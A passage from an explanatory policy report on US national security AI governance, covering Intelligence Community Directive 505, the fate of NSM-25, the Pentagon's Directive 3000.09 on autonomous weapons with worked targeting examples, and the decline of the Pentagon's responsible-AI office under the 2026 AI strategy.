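The clearest evidence that agencies acted on the Framework comes from the Intelligence Community. On 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines signed Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2025). It required the community's Chief AI Officer to set up a risk management framework that included at least the 2024 Framework's use restrictions and minimum practices. Individual agencies had to report waivers to that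 officer within three days and keep inventories of their restricted uses.

The directive was stricter than the Framework in some ways. It required periodic audits, a central register of AI models, and notice to recipients when AI had produced or substantially influenced the data they received, unless secrecy or operational needs prevented such notice. It applied to most AI that intelligence agencies used, whether or not it was part of a national security system. It therefore appears to have covered cases that OMB exempts, such as an intelligence agency screening job applicants with a routine administrative tool.

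ODNI later amended the directive to reflect President Trump's orders of 20 January 2025, including one on diversity programmes, but left its safeguards and its references to NSM-25 and the Framework in place. Because the directive incorporated many of those safeguards by reference, it was unclear which still applied after President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance".

The Pentagon held its first meeting on 29 October 2024, five days after President Biden signed NSM-25, to organise 66 actions from the memorandum, its classified annex and the Framework. John Turner, an official in the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), described the plans in DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House’s new rules* (2024). He expected that the reviews required by Directive 3000.09 could incorporate the new minimum practices.

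CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*, from late 2024, reported that the office was developing department-wide guidance on the minimum practices in M-24-10 and NSM-25 and had begun an internal list of AI uses. It also reported that the department had no waivers, but this referred to M-24-10, so it is not evidence about national security systems.

Neither the finished Pentagon guidance nor its equivalents from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice appear to be public. NSM-25 required all three departments to issue or update such guidance by 22 April 2025. They may have met the deadline without publishing the guidance, because they had to make it public only as far as was "feasible and appropriate". But the Pentagon had been slow with AI policy before. The DoD Inspector General found that two documents stemming from a February 2022 order by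 the Deputy Secretary were still drafts in June 2024.

Agencies also had reason to doubt that the rules would last. On 3 April 2025, less than three weeks before the deadline, OMB replaced M-24-10, the source of part of the Framework's high-impact list. Soon afterwards, in an interview for Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, described national security AI policy as being in "wait and see mode". He suggested that NSM-25 was still in force but presumably under review. Shaw had noted in January that a president could also informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of the memorandum, which would leave no public trace.

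None of these documents gives the number of waivers under the Framework, the size of any inventory, or an example of a system that an agency changed or abandoned because of the rules. NSM-25 required several departments to report their progress to the president by 21 July 2025, but did not require them to publish the reports. The Intelligence Community clearly adopted the safeguards on paper, and the Pentagon had begun to, but it is unknown whether either ever stopped a risky use as a result.

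### Praise and criticism

CSIS called the memorandum "by far the most comprehensive" document of its kind. Shaw noted that earlier AI policies had left out national security systems, dealt only with autonomous weapons or offered general principles, while NSM-25 came with concrete instructions for every national security agency. Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that the aim was to regulate sensitive uses of AI without banning them or slowing the technological race with China. This is a fair description, because an agency could pursue many of the prohibited uses in a slightly different form.

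Shaw reported a different complaint from some conservatives, who thought President Biden's AI policies treated safety mainly as a way to prevent harm, when it should help agencies adopt AI. Shaw expected the provisions on bias and discrimination to be removed first, because President Trump and other conservatives had promised to end "woke" government and generally thought such policies harmed competitiveness and free speech. Shaw added that a new president could easily remove these provisions and keep the rest.

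President Trump instead rescinded the whole memorandum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". That phrase most likely refers to the checks for bias and an instruction that Chief AI Officers promote "equity and inclusion". The assessments and testing took time, but agencies could waive them when they interfered with critical operations, and there is little public evidence of how much delay they caused.

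Mike Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw "a lot more continuity here than change" between NSM-25 and its replacement, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thought the loss was serious. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objected that the Framework had given agencies concrete steps for protecting people's rights, while the new memorandum contained little guidance on how to do so.

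## How does the Pentagon control autonomous weapons?

The 2024 Framework left the rules for AI in weapons to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. When President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, he kept the directive and ordered an update. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued one. The latest public text of the directive is therefore still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which then Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved that January.

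Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by how much of the targeting a person does. It sets design and testing rules for every weapon it covers and requires three senior officials to approve some of the more autonomous ones.

### Three categories of weapon

An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack. Because the definition depends on who picks the target, fairly simple machines can meet it. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

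Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Air-defence systems such as the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis often have an automatic mode for salvos of missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. In that mode, the system fires unless someone stops it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself in the final seconds. Semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further guidance after launch.

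The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons often depends on what counts as a specific target group. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model. If an officer sends a drone to destroy six tanks that a scout has just spotted, the drone is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer sends it to destroy any tank of that model in the valley, it is acting as an autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets.

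### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

All weapons under the directive, including semi-autonomous ones, must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never specified what "appropriate" means. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible, because the right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

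Human judgment in this sense means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is broader than manual control and doesn't require it. A commander has exercised judgment if they understand how the weapon behaves, choose the area and time, and check the plan against the law of war before launching. That remains true even if the weapon finds its target twenty minutes later with nobody watching.

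Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text does not require this. "In the loop" normally means that a person selects each target or target group, and the directive has an approval procedure for weapons that work without this. The official may have been describing military practice, which can change without any change to the directive.

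The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban them. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, had called the 2012 version the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, attributes this partly to a misreading of the ten-year lifespan that all Pentagon directives have. Some leaders inside the department also wrongly treated the review process as a barrier to building such weapons at all.

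Critics such as Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want to outlaw weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", along with all autonomous weapons that target people. The US government opposes a ban. In another 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service also quotes, it argued that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians.

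The two sides disagree partly about what counts as success. The directive requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims, and specifies that this does not mean never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be the right answer for a weapon that hunts people or that nobody meaningfully controls. The government's argument about accuracy could be right for some weapons and wrong for others, so it matters a lot how well the Pentagon tests each one.

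### Testing

The testing rules apply to every weapon under the directive, including those that are exempt from senior review. Tests have to be realistic and give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

- works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures
- completes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stops or asks an operator for input
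- is robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences.

Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody designed or expected. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Changes to a weapon already in use can lead to further tests. For example, if the Army updates a drone's software to recognise a new kind of vehicle, testers should check that the update has not weakened a safety feature.

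None of these rules sets a numerical standard. The directive requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but does not set any itself, so the responsible officials decide what counts as "sufficient confidence."

### Senior review

Autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval unless an exemption applies, and three officials must all agree in each round. Before formal development, those officials are the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

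| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or stops or asks for input; its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate finding |
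| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in time |
| Operators | No separate finding | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
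| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | The weapon's use of AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Formal development starts fairly late, at a decision point called "Milestone B" in major programmes and after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design in others. Laboratory work and field experiments come earlier and need no senior approval. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, even its most advanced autonomous projects were still at this experimental stage, according to Breaking Defense. But the definition of fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so the armed forces need the second approval before they use an experimental weapon in war.

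If a weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures later change enough to fall outside its approval, the new version has to go through both rounds of review again.

The procedure depends on someone recognising that a weapon needs review. The armed services and defence agencies must submit their own weapons. A working group from several Pentagon offices will advise them on whether a weapon needs review, but only if they ask. Human Rights Watch noted that it was unclear who made the final decision. Acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record when officials decide that a weapon is exempt. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* noted.

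### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, also selecting only equipment as targets
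- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

The case for the defensive exemptions is strong against incoming missiles, because people may have only seconds to respond and a missile has nobody in it. The case is weaker for defending uncrewed vehicles, where the exemption doesn't require a sudden or overwhelming attack. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon for self-defence without senior approval, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them. Tanks are equipment but usually have people inside.

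The Deputy Secretary can also waive senior review for "urgent military need" if any of the reviewing officials requests it. The text doesn't define that need or limit how long a waiver lasts, whereas waivers under the 2024 Framework expired after a year unless an official renewed them. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the statute, the Secretary must now notify Congress of each waiver and its expected duration within 30 days.

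A waiver lets a programme skip the three officials' two approvals and the findings that go with them. The testing rules and a separate duty to conduct legal reviews are in other parts of the directive, so they would still apply.

### What the directive does not cover

The directive does not cover unguided bombs and shells, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, mines, unexploded ordnance, or unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones.

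Two other exclusions matter more for advanced AI. One is for autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber capabilities. An AI program that chose which enemy computers to attack and disabled them would not need approval under the directive, even if it cut power to a hospital. The now-rescinded 2024 Framework required safeguards for some software of this kind.

The other exclusion covers any system that is not a "weapon system", a term the directive takes from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. Planning tools, intelligence databases and chatbots can influence a decision to kill someone without being weapons in the ordinary sense.

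The directive also binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch pointed out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. The group also noted that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

### What changed in 2023

The revision kept the three categories, the two rounds of approval and the phrase about human judgment from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), so Horowitz's description of it as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" is mostly fair. But several of the smaller changes affect which weapons get a review and what reviewers have to find.

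The revision made the process easier to follow by adding a flowchart and the working group, and it updated the officials named in the policy to reflect changes in their jobs. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the old version required approval without explaining how to get it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would encourage programme managers to go ahead, since they now knew which requirements they had to meet.

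Some requirements became stricter. Weapons must now keep their attacks within an intended area as well as an intended time, and reviewers must consider the risk to non-targets before development starts. The Pentagon also added its AI ethics principles to the text. Kahn emphasised that even old weapons now clearly need review if an upgrade makes them autonomous.

Other changes loosened the rules. The 2023 version added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and wording that lets a weapon defend a base from somewhere else over a network. Breaking Defense warned that a remote supervisor might lose contact with such a weapon while it could still fire, which might save lives during a missile attack but lead to deaths after a technical fault. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if communications failed.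 The 2023 version has no specific rule for what a weapon should do if it loses its link. It relies on the exemption's general wording, under which a drone meant to switch to autonomous attack when it loses its link needs senior review.

The 2012 version also barred the Deputy Secretary from waiving the legal review that was part of senior approval. The 2023 version drops that restriction but keeps the separate requirement to conduct legal reviews.

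Human Rights Watch objected to several changes of wording. The 2012 version required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 version required only that the measures provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording is weaker but more accurate, since testing cannot guarantee how a complex system will behave in combat. The group also objected that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control". An official answered that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

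Human Rights Watch's complaint about the new definition of an "unintended engagement" is less convincing. The old definition covered force that damaged unintended targets, and the new one covers force used "against" them. The group feared that the Pentagon would now ignore harm to civilian infrastructure near a legitimate target. But both definitions expressly include unacceptable collateral damage, so the change probably matters less than the group feared.

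### Example: a munition that picks its own targets

Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area, then dive into a target and explode. Suppose the Army wants one that can search an area of ten by ten kilometres for half an hour and attack any tank of a certain enemy model. Officials would apply the flowchart to it as follows.

The munition is clearly a weapon, and the directive expressly covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The first step in the flowchart is to check whether an earlier approval covers the weapon, or whether the Army intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. This munition is new, so no earlier approval covers it. It isn't semi-autonomous, because the operator chooses a model of tank rather than a particular group of tanks.

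The Army needs senior approval before formal development because none of the exemptions applies. The munition is for attack, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption for defending people, bases or uncrewed vehicles, and its explosive warhead rules out the exemption for non-lethal force.

The three officials would want to know what else in the search area might look like the tank. Suppose the recognition software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a target. It will probably make no mistakes in a stretch of desert with ten civilian vehicles, but in a town with a thousand, it will mistake about ten for targets. The officials might approve the munition for the desert only, and a later plan to use it in towns would require a new review, even if the munition had not changed.

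The result could be different if the Army used the same drone but had an operator confirm each target. The Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril, works roughly this way, according to Just Security. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack.

The directive is not entirely clear about whether semi-autonomous weapons that also have an autonomous mode need review. Its main text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, while its flowchart bases the exemption on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon. If the Army promised to leave a drone's autonomous mode switched off, the drone might be exempt under the flowchart but still need review under the main text. If it were exempted, commanders could not switch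 that mode on later without approval.

### Example: a language model that ranks targets

Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to review intelligence reports and drone footage. The model lists 50 possible targets, ranked by military value, with a short explanation of each. An officer chooses targets from the list, and an artillery unit fires at them.

The flowchart probably does not apply to the model. The model runs on a computer at headquarters and fires nothing, so the Pentagon can treat it as a non-weapon system. The 2023 list of exclusions includes such systems, which the 2012 list did not mention.

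The Army could instead treat the model as part of a larger weapon system that includes the artillery. The system still wouldn't need senior review, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows software to point out potential targets and rank them, provided that an operator decides which to attack. But it would have to meet rules on testing, training, controls and human judgment that this directive doesn't impose on a headquarters tool that is not a weapon system.

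Because an officer makes the choice, the model doesn't need senior review, but the directive sets no minimum for how much time or information the officer must have. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to NOTUS. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers were presumably working at once, so the figure doesn't show that anyone approved a target without checking it. Even if an officer had accepted every suggestion after a glance, though, the software would still have counted as advice to a human.

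### Proposals to change the definitions

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose closing this gap by treating targeting software as a weapon in its own right. They would define an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or directs munitions from elsewhere. They argue that this follows the directive's logic, since its definition already depends on who chooses the target, not on what the machine looks like.

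Bondar and Mande draw their main evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. A single small attack drone can need three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Armies that want to use thousands of drones at once therefore have a strong reason to let software divide up the work. Bondar and Mande expect this software eventually to choose targets and assign weapons to them without an operator.

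The proposal would help most in that future case. It would not send the example's ranking model to senior review, because an officer still makes the choice. But it might bring the model under the directive's testing and training rules, because CSIS wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, that could include mapping and intelligence software used across the armed forces, so the Pentagon would have to decide how indirect a contribution to a kill the directive should cover.

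Just Security argues for smaller changes, starting with a clearer definition of a "specific target group". Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for each tank separately. If they are, they might end up deciding which tanks belonged to the original formation, which would make it harder to hold the commander responsible for a mistake. The Pentagon could settle this with a few sentences, such as a requirement for a new human decision once a group breaks up.

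Just Security also recommends that the directive address AI agents that plan and carry out military tasks in several steps. It is unclear which existing category, if any, would apply to them. Both proposals describe the definitions as lagging behind the software, but only CSIS offers replacement wording.

### The overdue update

The update that President Trump ordered in NSPM-11 was due on 3 September, but the memorandum does not specify which rules should change. The new version must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls both for removing unnecessary barriers to deployment and for reliable, controllable systems. The Pentagon could use those instructions to justify either faster or stricter reviews.

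Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then restrict American access to bases or airspace. An enemy that understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

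Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. Several concerned issues outside the directive's current scope, such as how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by software that only recommends targets. About a week after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS there had been no reply.

Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite, and told NOTUS that the armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. That is reasonable for friendly fire, since troops will avoid a weapon that might attack them, but less reassuring for foreign civilians, who have no say in what the Pentagon buys. Horowitz also thought Congress could help by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

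The Pentagon may have finished an update without publishing it, but it released both the 2012 and 2023 versions. The 2023 text stays in force until the department replaces it, despite the missed deadline. The delay is unsurprising because a full reissue ordinarily takes 160 workdays, so one that started on the day of the memorandum would end in late January 2027.

Hegseth has used memos to speed up work on drones and on defences against them. One, dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Some of these weapons already qualify for the directive's defensive exemptions, and their remaining checks include testing and legal review. The reporting requirement puts pressure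 on officials who want more time for either.

The Pentagon is also moving ahead with its planned Autonomous Warfare Command under the existing text. Vincent reported that the Pentagon has approved the command's mission, which is to build uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

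## What became of the Pentagon's responsible-AI policies?

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, while the Pentagon's wider AI policy also covers software that analyses footage, plans operations or predicts when an engine will fail. That policy rests on five ethical principles from 2020. The Pentagon has not publicly dropped them, but since 2025 the office responsible for them has lost staff and seniority, and Defense Secretary Hegseth has ordered it to put speed first.

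### The five principles

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles for the whole department in February 2020. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The table shows roughly what each principle requires of the people who build and use software that spots military vehicles in drone footage.

| Principle | The engineer should | The commander should |
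|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Take care in building the software, and answer for it | Use judgment about its output, and answer for the result |
| Equitable | Take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias | Watch for places where the software does worse |
| Traceable | Document the data, design and methods so that others can audit them | Understand how the software works and where it fails |
| Reliable | Define what the software is for, and test it for that use throughout its life | Keep to the use that the engineers tested |
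| Governable | Build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch the software off | Switch it off if it misbehaves |

In a military setting, "equitable" is partly about accuracy. If engineers train the software mostly on footage from one region, it may mistake farm vehicles in another region for military ones, and the people who live there bear the risk.

The principles leave a lot to judgment. They require staff to use "appropriate" care and have an "appropriate" understanding of the technology, but they don't define "appropriate". Outside the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, they also don't require any official to certify that a project complies.

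The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, started working the principles into its purchases and prototypes in March 2020. It tried out methods on several AI projects and published guidelines in November 2021, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*.

### The pathway and the toolkit

In June 2022 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, signed an implementation pathway that divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" across the department. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, led the work. It had opened that February as a merger of four older offices and was also responsible for speeding up AI adoption.

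CDAO released its main product under the pathway, a toolkit, in November 2023. The toolkit takes a project team through six steps, from setting the project's foundations to logging decisions and monitoring the system in use. The method centers on the "statement of concern", a short factual description of a risk, according to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*.

For the vehicle-spotting software, a team might write that the training footage contains no snow, so the software may miss vehicles in winter. A responsibility matrix would help the team decide who should deal with the problem, perhaps an engineer who collects winter footage and a programme manager who answers for the result. The team could then choose from a list of more than 70 tools, mostly open source, to measure the improvement, and record what it did.

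None of these steps could stop a programme. CDAO's release announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), called the toolkit a "voluntary process", so a team could skip it. A team could also complete every step, record the winter problem and field the software anyway.

Officials could stop a project only through other procedures, such as the senior reviews for autonomous weapons and the cybersecurity authorisation that every Pentagon system needs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to apply that authorisation to AI. But it lets each part of the department set its own tolerance for risk, within department-wide requirements. For expectations about how well an AI system should perform, it refers readers to the toolkit, which is voluntary.

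### What auditors found

The Pentagon was slow to settle who was in charge. The DoD Inspector General reviewed policies and drafts and interviewed officials in four offices for its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024), which ran from January 2023 to June 2024. The evaluators had also planned to examine CDAO's purchases and products, but they covered only strategy and policy after finding that much of that work was unfinished.

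One of the two overdue drafts described earlier was CDAO's own charter, due on 1 June 2022. Officials blamed the delay on a staff shortage and the amount of coordination the charter needed. More than 60 policy documents still named one of the four merged offices as their owner, and the new drafts would absorb or cancel only six of them. CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about who was responsible for the "digital infrastructure" that AI runs on. Federal News Network reported that CDAO had its charter by December 2024, about two and a half years late.

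The DoD Inspector General worried mainly that the department might be missing the benefits of AI. The evaluation did not test whether any system followed the five principles.

For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four at the Pentagon that it chose from a classified list of over 200 AI activities. It read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. None of the agencies was systematically collecting lessons from these purchases, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract. All four agreed to start. The sample was too small to represent the Pentagon as a whole, but it suggests that teams had no regular way to share useful safeguards they discovered.

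The most direct evidence on the principles is GAO's October 2026 finding, mentioned earlier, that projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. This is to be expected, since teams can ignore the guidelines.

### A weaker office

CDAO still had a Responsible AI unit in February 2025, according to its organisation chart (CDAO 2025). A year later, most posts in the office overseeing responsible AI were empty. MeriTalk reported a wave of departures among CDAO's senior leaders and technical staff after President Trump returned to office. CDAO also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate after reviews tied to the administration's spending cuts, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*.

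CDAO used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the move as intended to drive AI adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argued that it would slow adoption by treating AI as a research project. But Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had let the office move "much more quickly".

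Both sides were arguing about how fast the Pentagon would adopt AI. The change mattered for the safeguards because the office responsible for them now reported to a lower-ranking official with a strong interest in fielding new technology.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a six-page memo, published by the Department of War (2026), that set out a new AI strategy. Its goal is to make the armed forces an "AI-first" force. Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader:

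- Swarm Forge, to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI
- Agent Network, to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes
- Ender's Foundry, to improve simulations
- Open Arsenal, to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years"
- Project Grant, to make deterrence more responsive
- GenAI.mil, to give about three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models
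- Enterprise Agents, to use AI agents in office work.

The seven projects had six months to hold their first demonstrations with users, and their leaders had to report progress monthly. Each service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow them. An official who refused CDAO's request for data had seven days to justify the refusal to the Under Secretary.

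Hegseth also wanted new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. This favors vendors who deliver quickly and leaves little time for testing. If a thorough test takes six weeks, the Pentagon must either miss the target or start using the model before the test ends.

The memo's most quoted line on risk is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend, but in a bureaucracy it can also mean agreement between offices. Either way, Hegseth was telling officials to accept some known problems in order to move faster.

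The section on "blockers" has more practical force. In it, Hegseth told officials to remove obstacles in areas including test and evaluation, certification, security authorisations, contracting and hiring, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering was to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute.

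Read literally, that power covers most of the Pentagon's own AI safeguards, including the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, but its actual reach is unclear. Under the directive, the Deputy Secretary can waive senior review, and Hegseth did not say whether the board could bypass that arrangement. The 2024 Framework was also still in force in January, and it allowed only the Chief Digital and AI Officer to waive its safeguards.

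The same Under Secretary now oversees CDAO, sets up the board that can waive its policies, and is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. This lets one person speed up a decision across several offices, but leaves fewer independent officials to object.

Hegseth addressed earlier work on responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He rejected AI models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. He also required models free of vendors' limits on lawful military use, and ordered "any lawful use" terms in contracts. The passage does not mention the five principles or address most of what they cover, such as who answers for a mistake and whether a commander can switch a system off.

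### Which documents survive

Hegseth told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, but did not cancel any of it by name. The Arms Control Association took the order to imply that the department would reassess earlier restraints. The public record shows the following:

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI strategy of 2018 | Replaced in November 2023 |
| Ethical principles of 2020 | No public withdrawal; still part of Directive 3000.09 |
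| Implementation pathway of 2022 | No public withdrawal; the July 2025 cybersecurity guide treats it as current |
| Toolkit of 2023 | No public withdrawal; available in February 2026, and still voluntary |
| AI adoption strategy of 2023 | No public withdrawal; the January 2026 strategy sets new priorities |
| 2024 Framework | Rescinded in June 2026 |

The principles are the most secure, because removing them from the directive would require a formal change. The update President Trump ordered gives the Pentagon an opportunity to make such a change. The pathway and toolkit depend much more on people to promote them, answer questions and keep them up to date.

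In September 2025 the Responsible AI Toolkit's home page called it the "Reliable" AI Toolkit, but still cited the ethical principles. In February 2026, after Hegseth's memo, another CDAO page used the old name and offered the toolkit as a way to check projects against the "DoW AI Ethical Principles".

### New rules for targeting and software

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the armed services' shared guide to choosing and attacking targets, but did not publish the text. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report based on internal documents. Under the earlier doctrine, a human operator starts each action. The new version envisages AI systems starting some steps themselves while a human supervises.

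A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own, and that military leaders still decide when to use force. This is compatible with the new doctrine. For example, software could detect a missile launcher in satellite images, order a drone to take a closer look, match the launcher to an available weapon and send an officer a proposed strike. The officer would still decide whether to fire, so the software would probably not need senior review under Directive 3000.09, even though it had determined which target reached the officer and when.

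Feinberg also planned to make the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, targeting software supplied by Palantir, a "program of record" with stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every combatant command already used the software.

The rules for writing software with AI have become stricter on paper. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 encourages the use of AI but treats the code it produces as "unverified input", according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Developers must review AI-generated code for security flaws, safety problems and subtle bugs, and put it through the same kinds of checks as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security.

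The instruction keeps much of the 2020 principles without relying on a voluntary toolkit. Developers stay accountable for the code. Teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, meet performance benchmarks before deployment, and monitor AI-enabled capabilities afterwards. They should also use tools that flag "unintended bias". That phrase is close to the "equitable" principle, although Hegseth had condemned "social ideology" in AI eight months earlier. Staff may not enter non-public code into AI services that the Pentagon has not approved.

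These requirements matter because an error in military software can spread to every unit that installs it. But the instruction covers making and managing software, so it gives no extra time or information to an officer who receives a list of proposed targets.

### Did the old safeguards slow useful systems?

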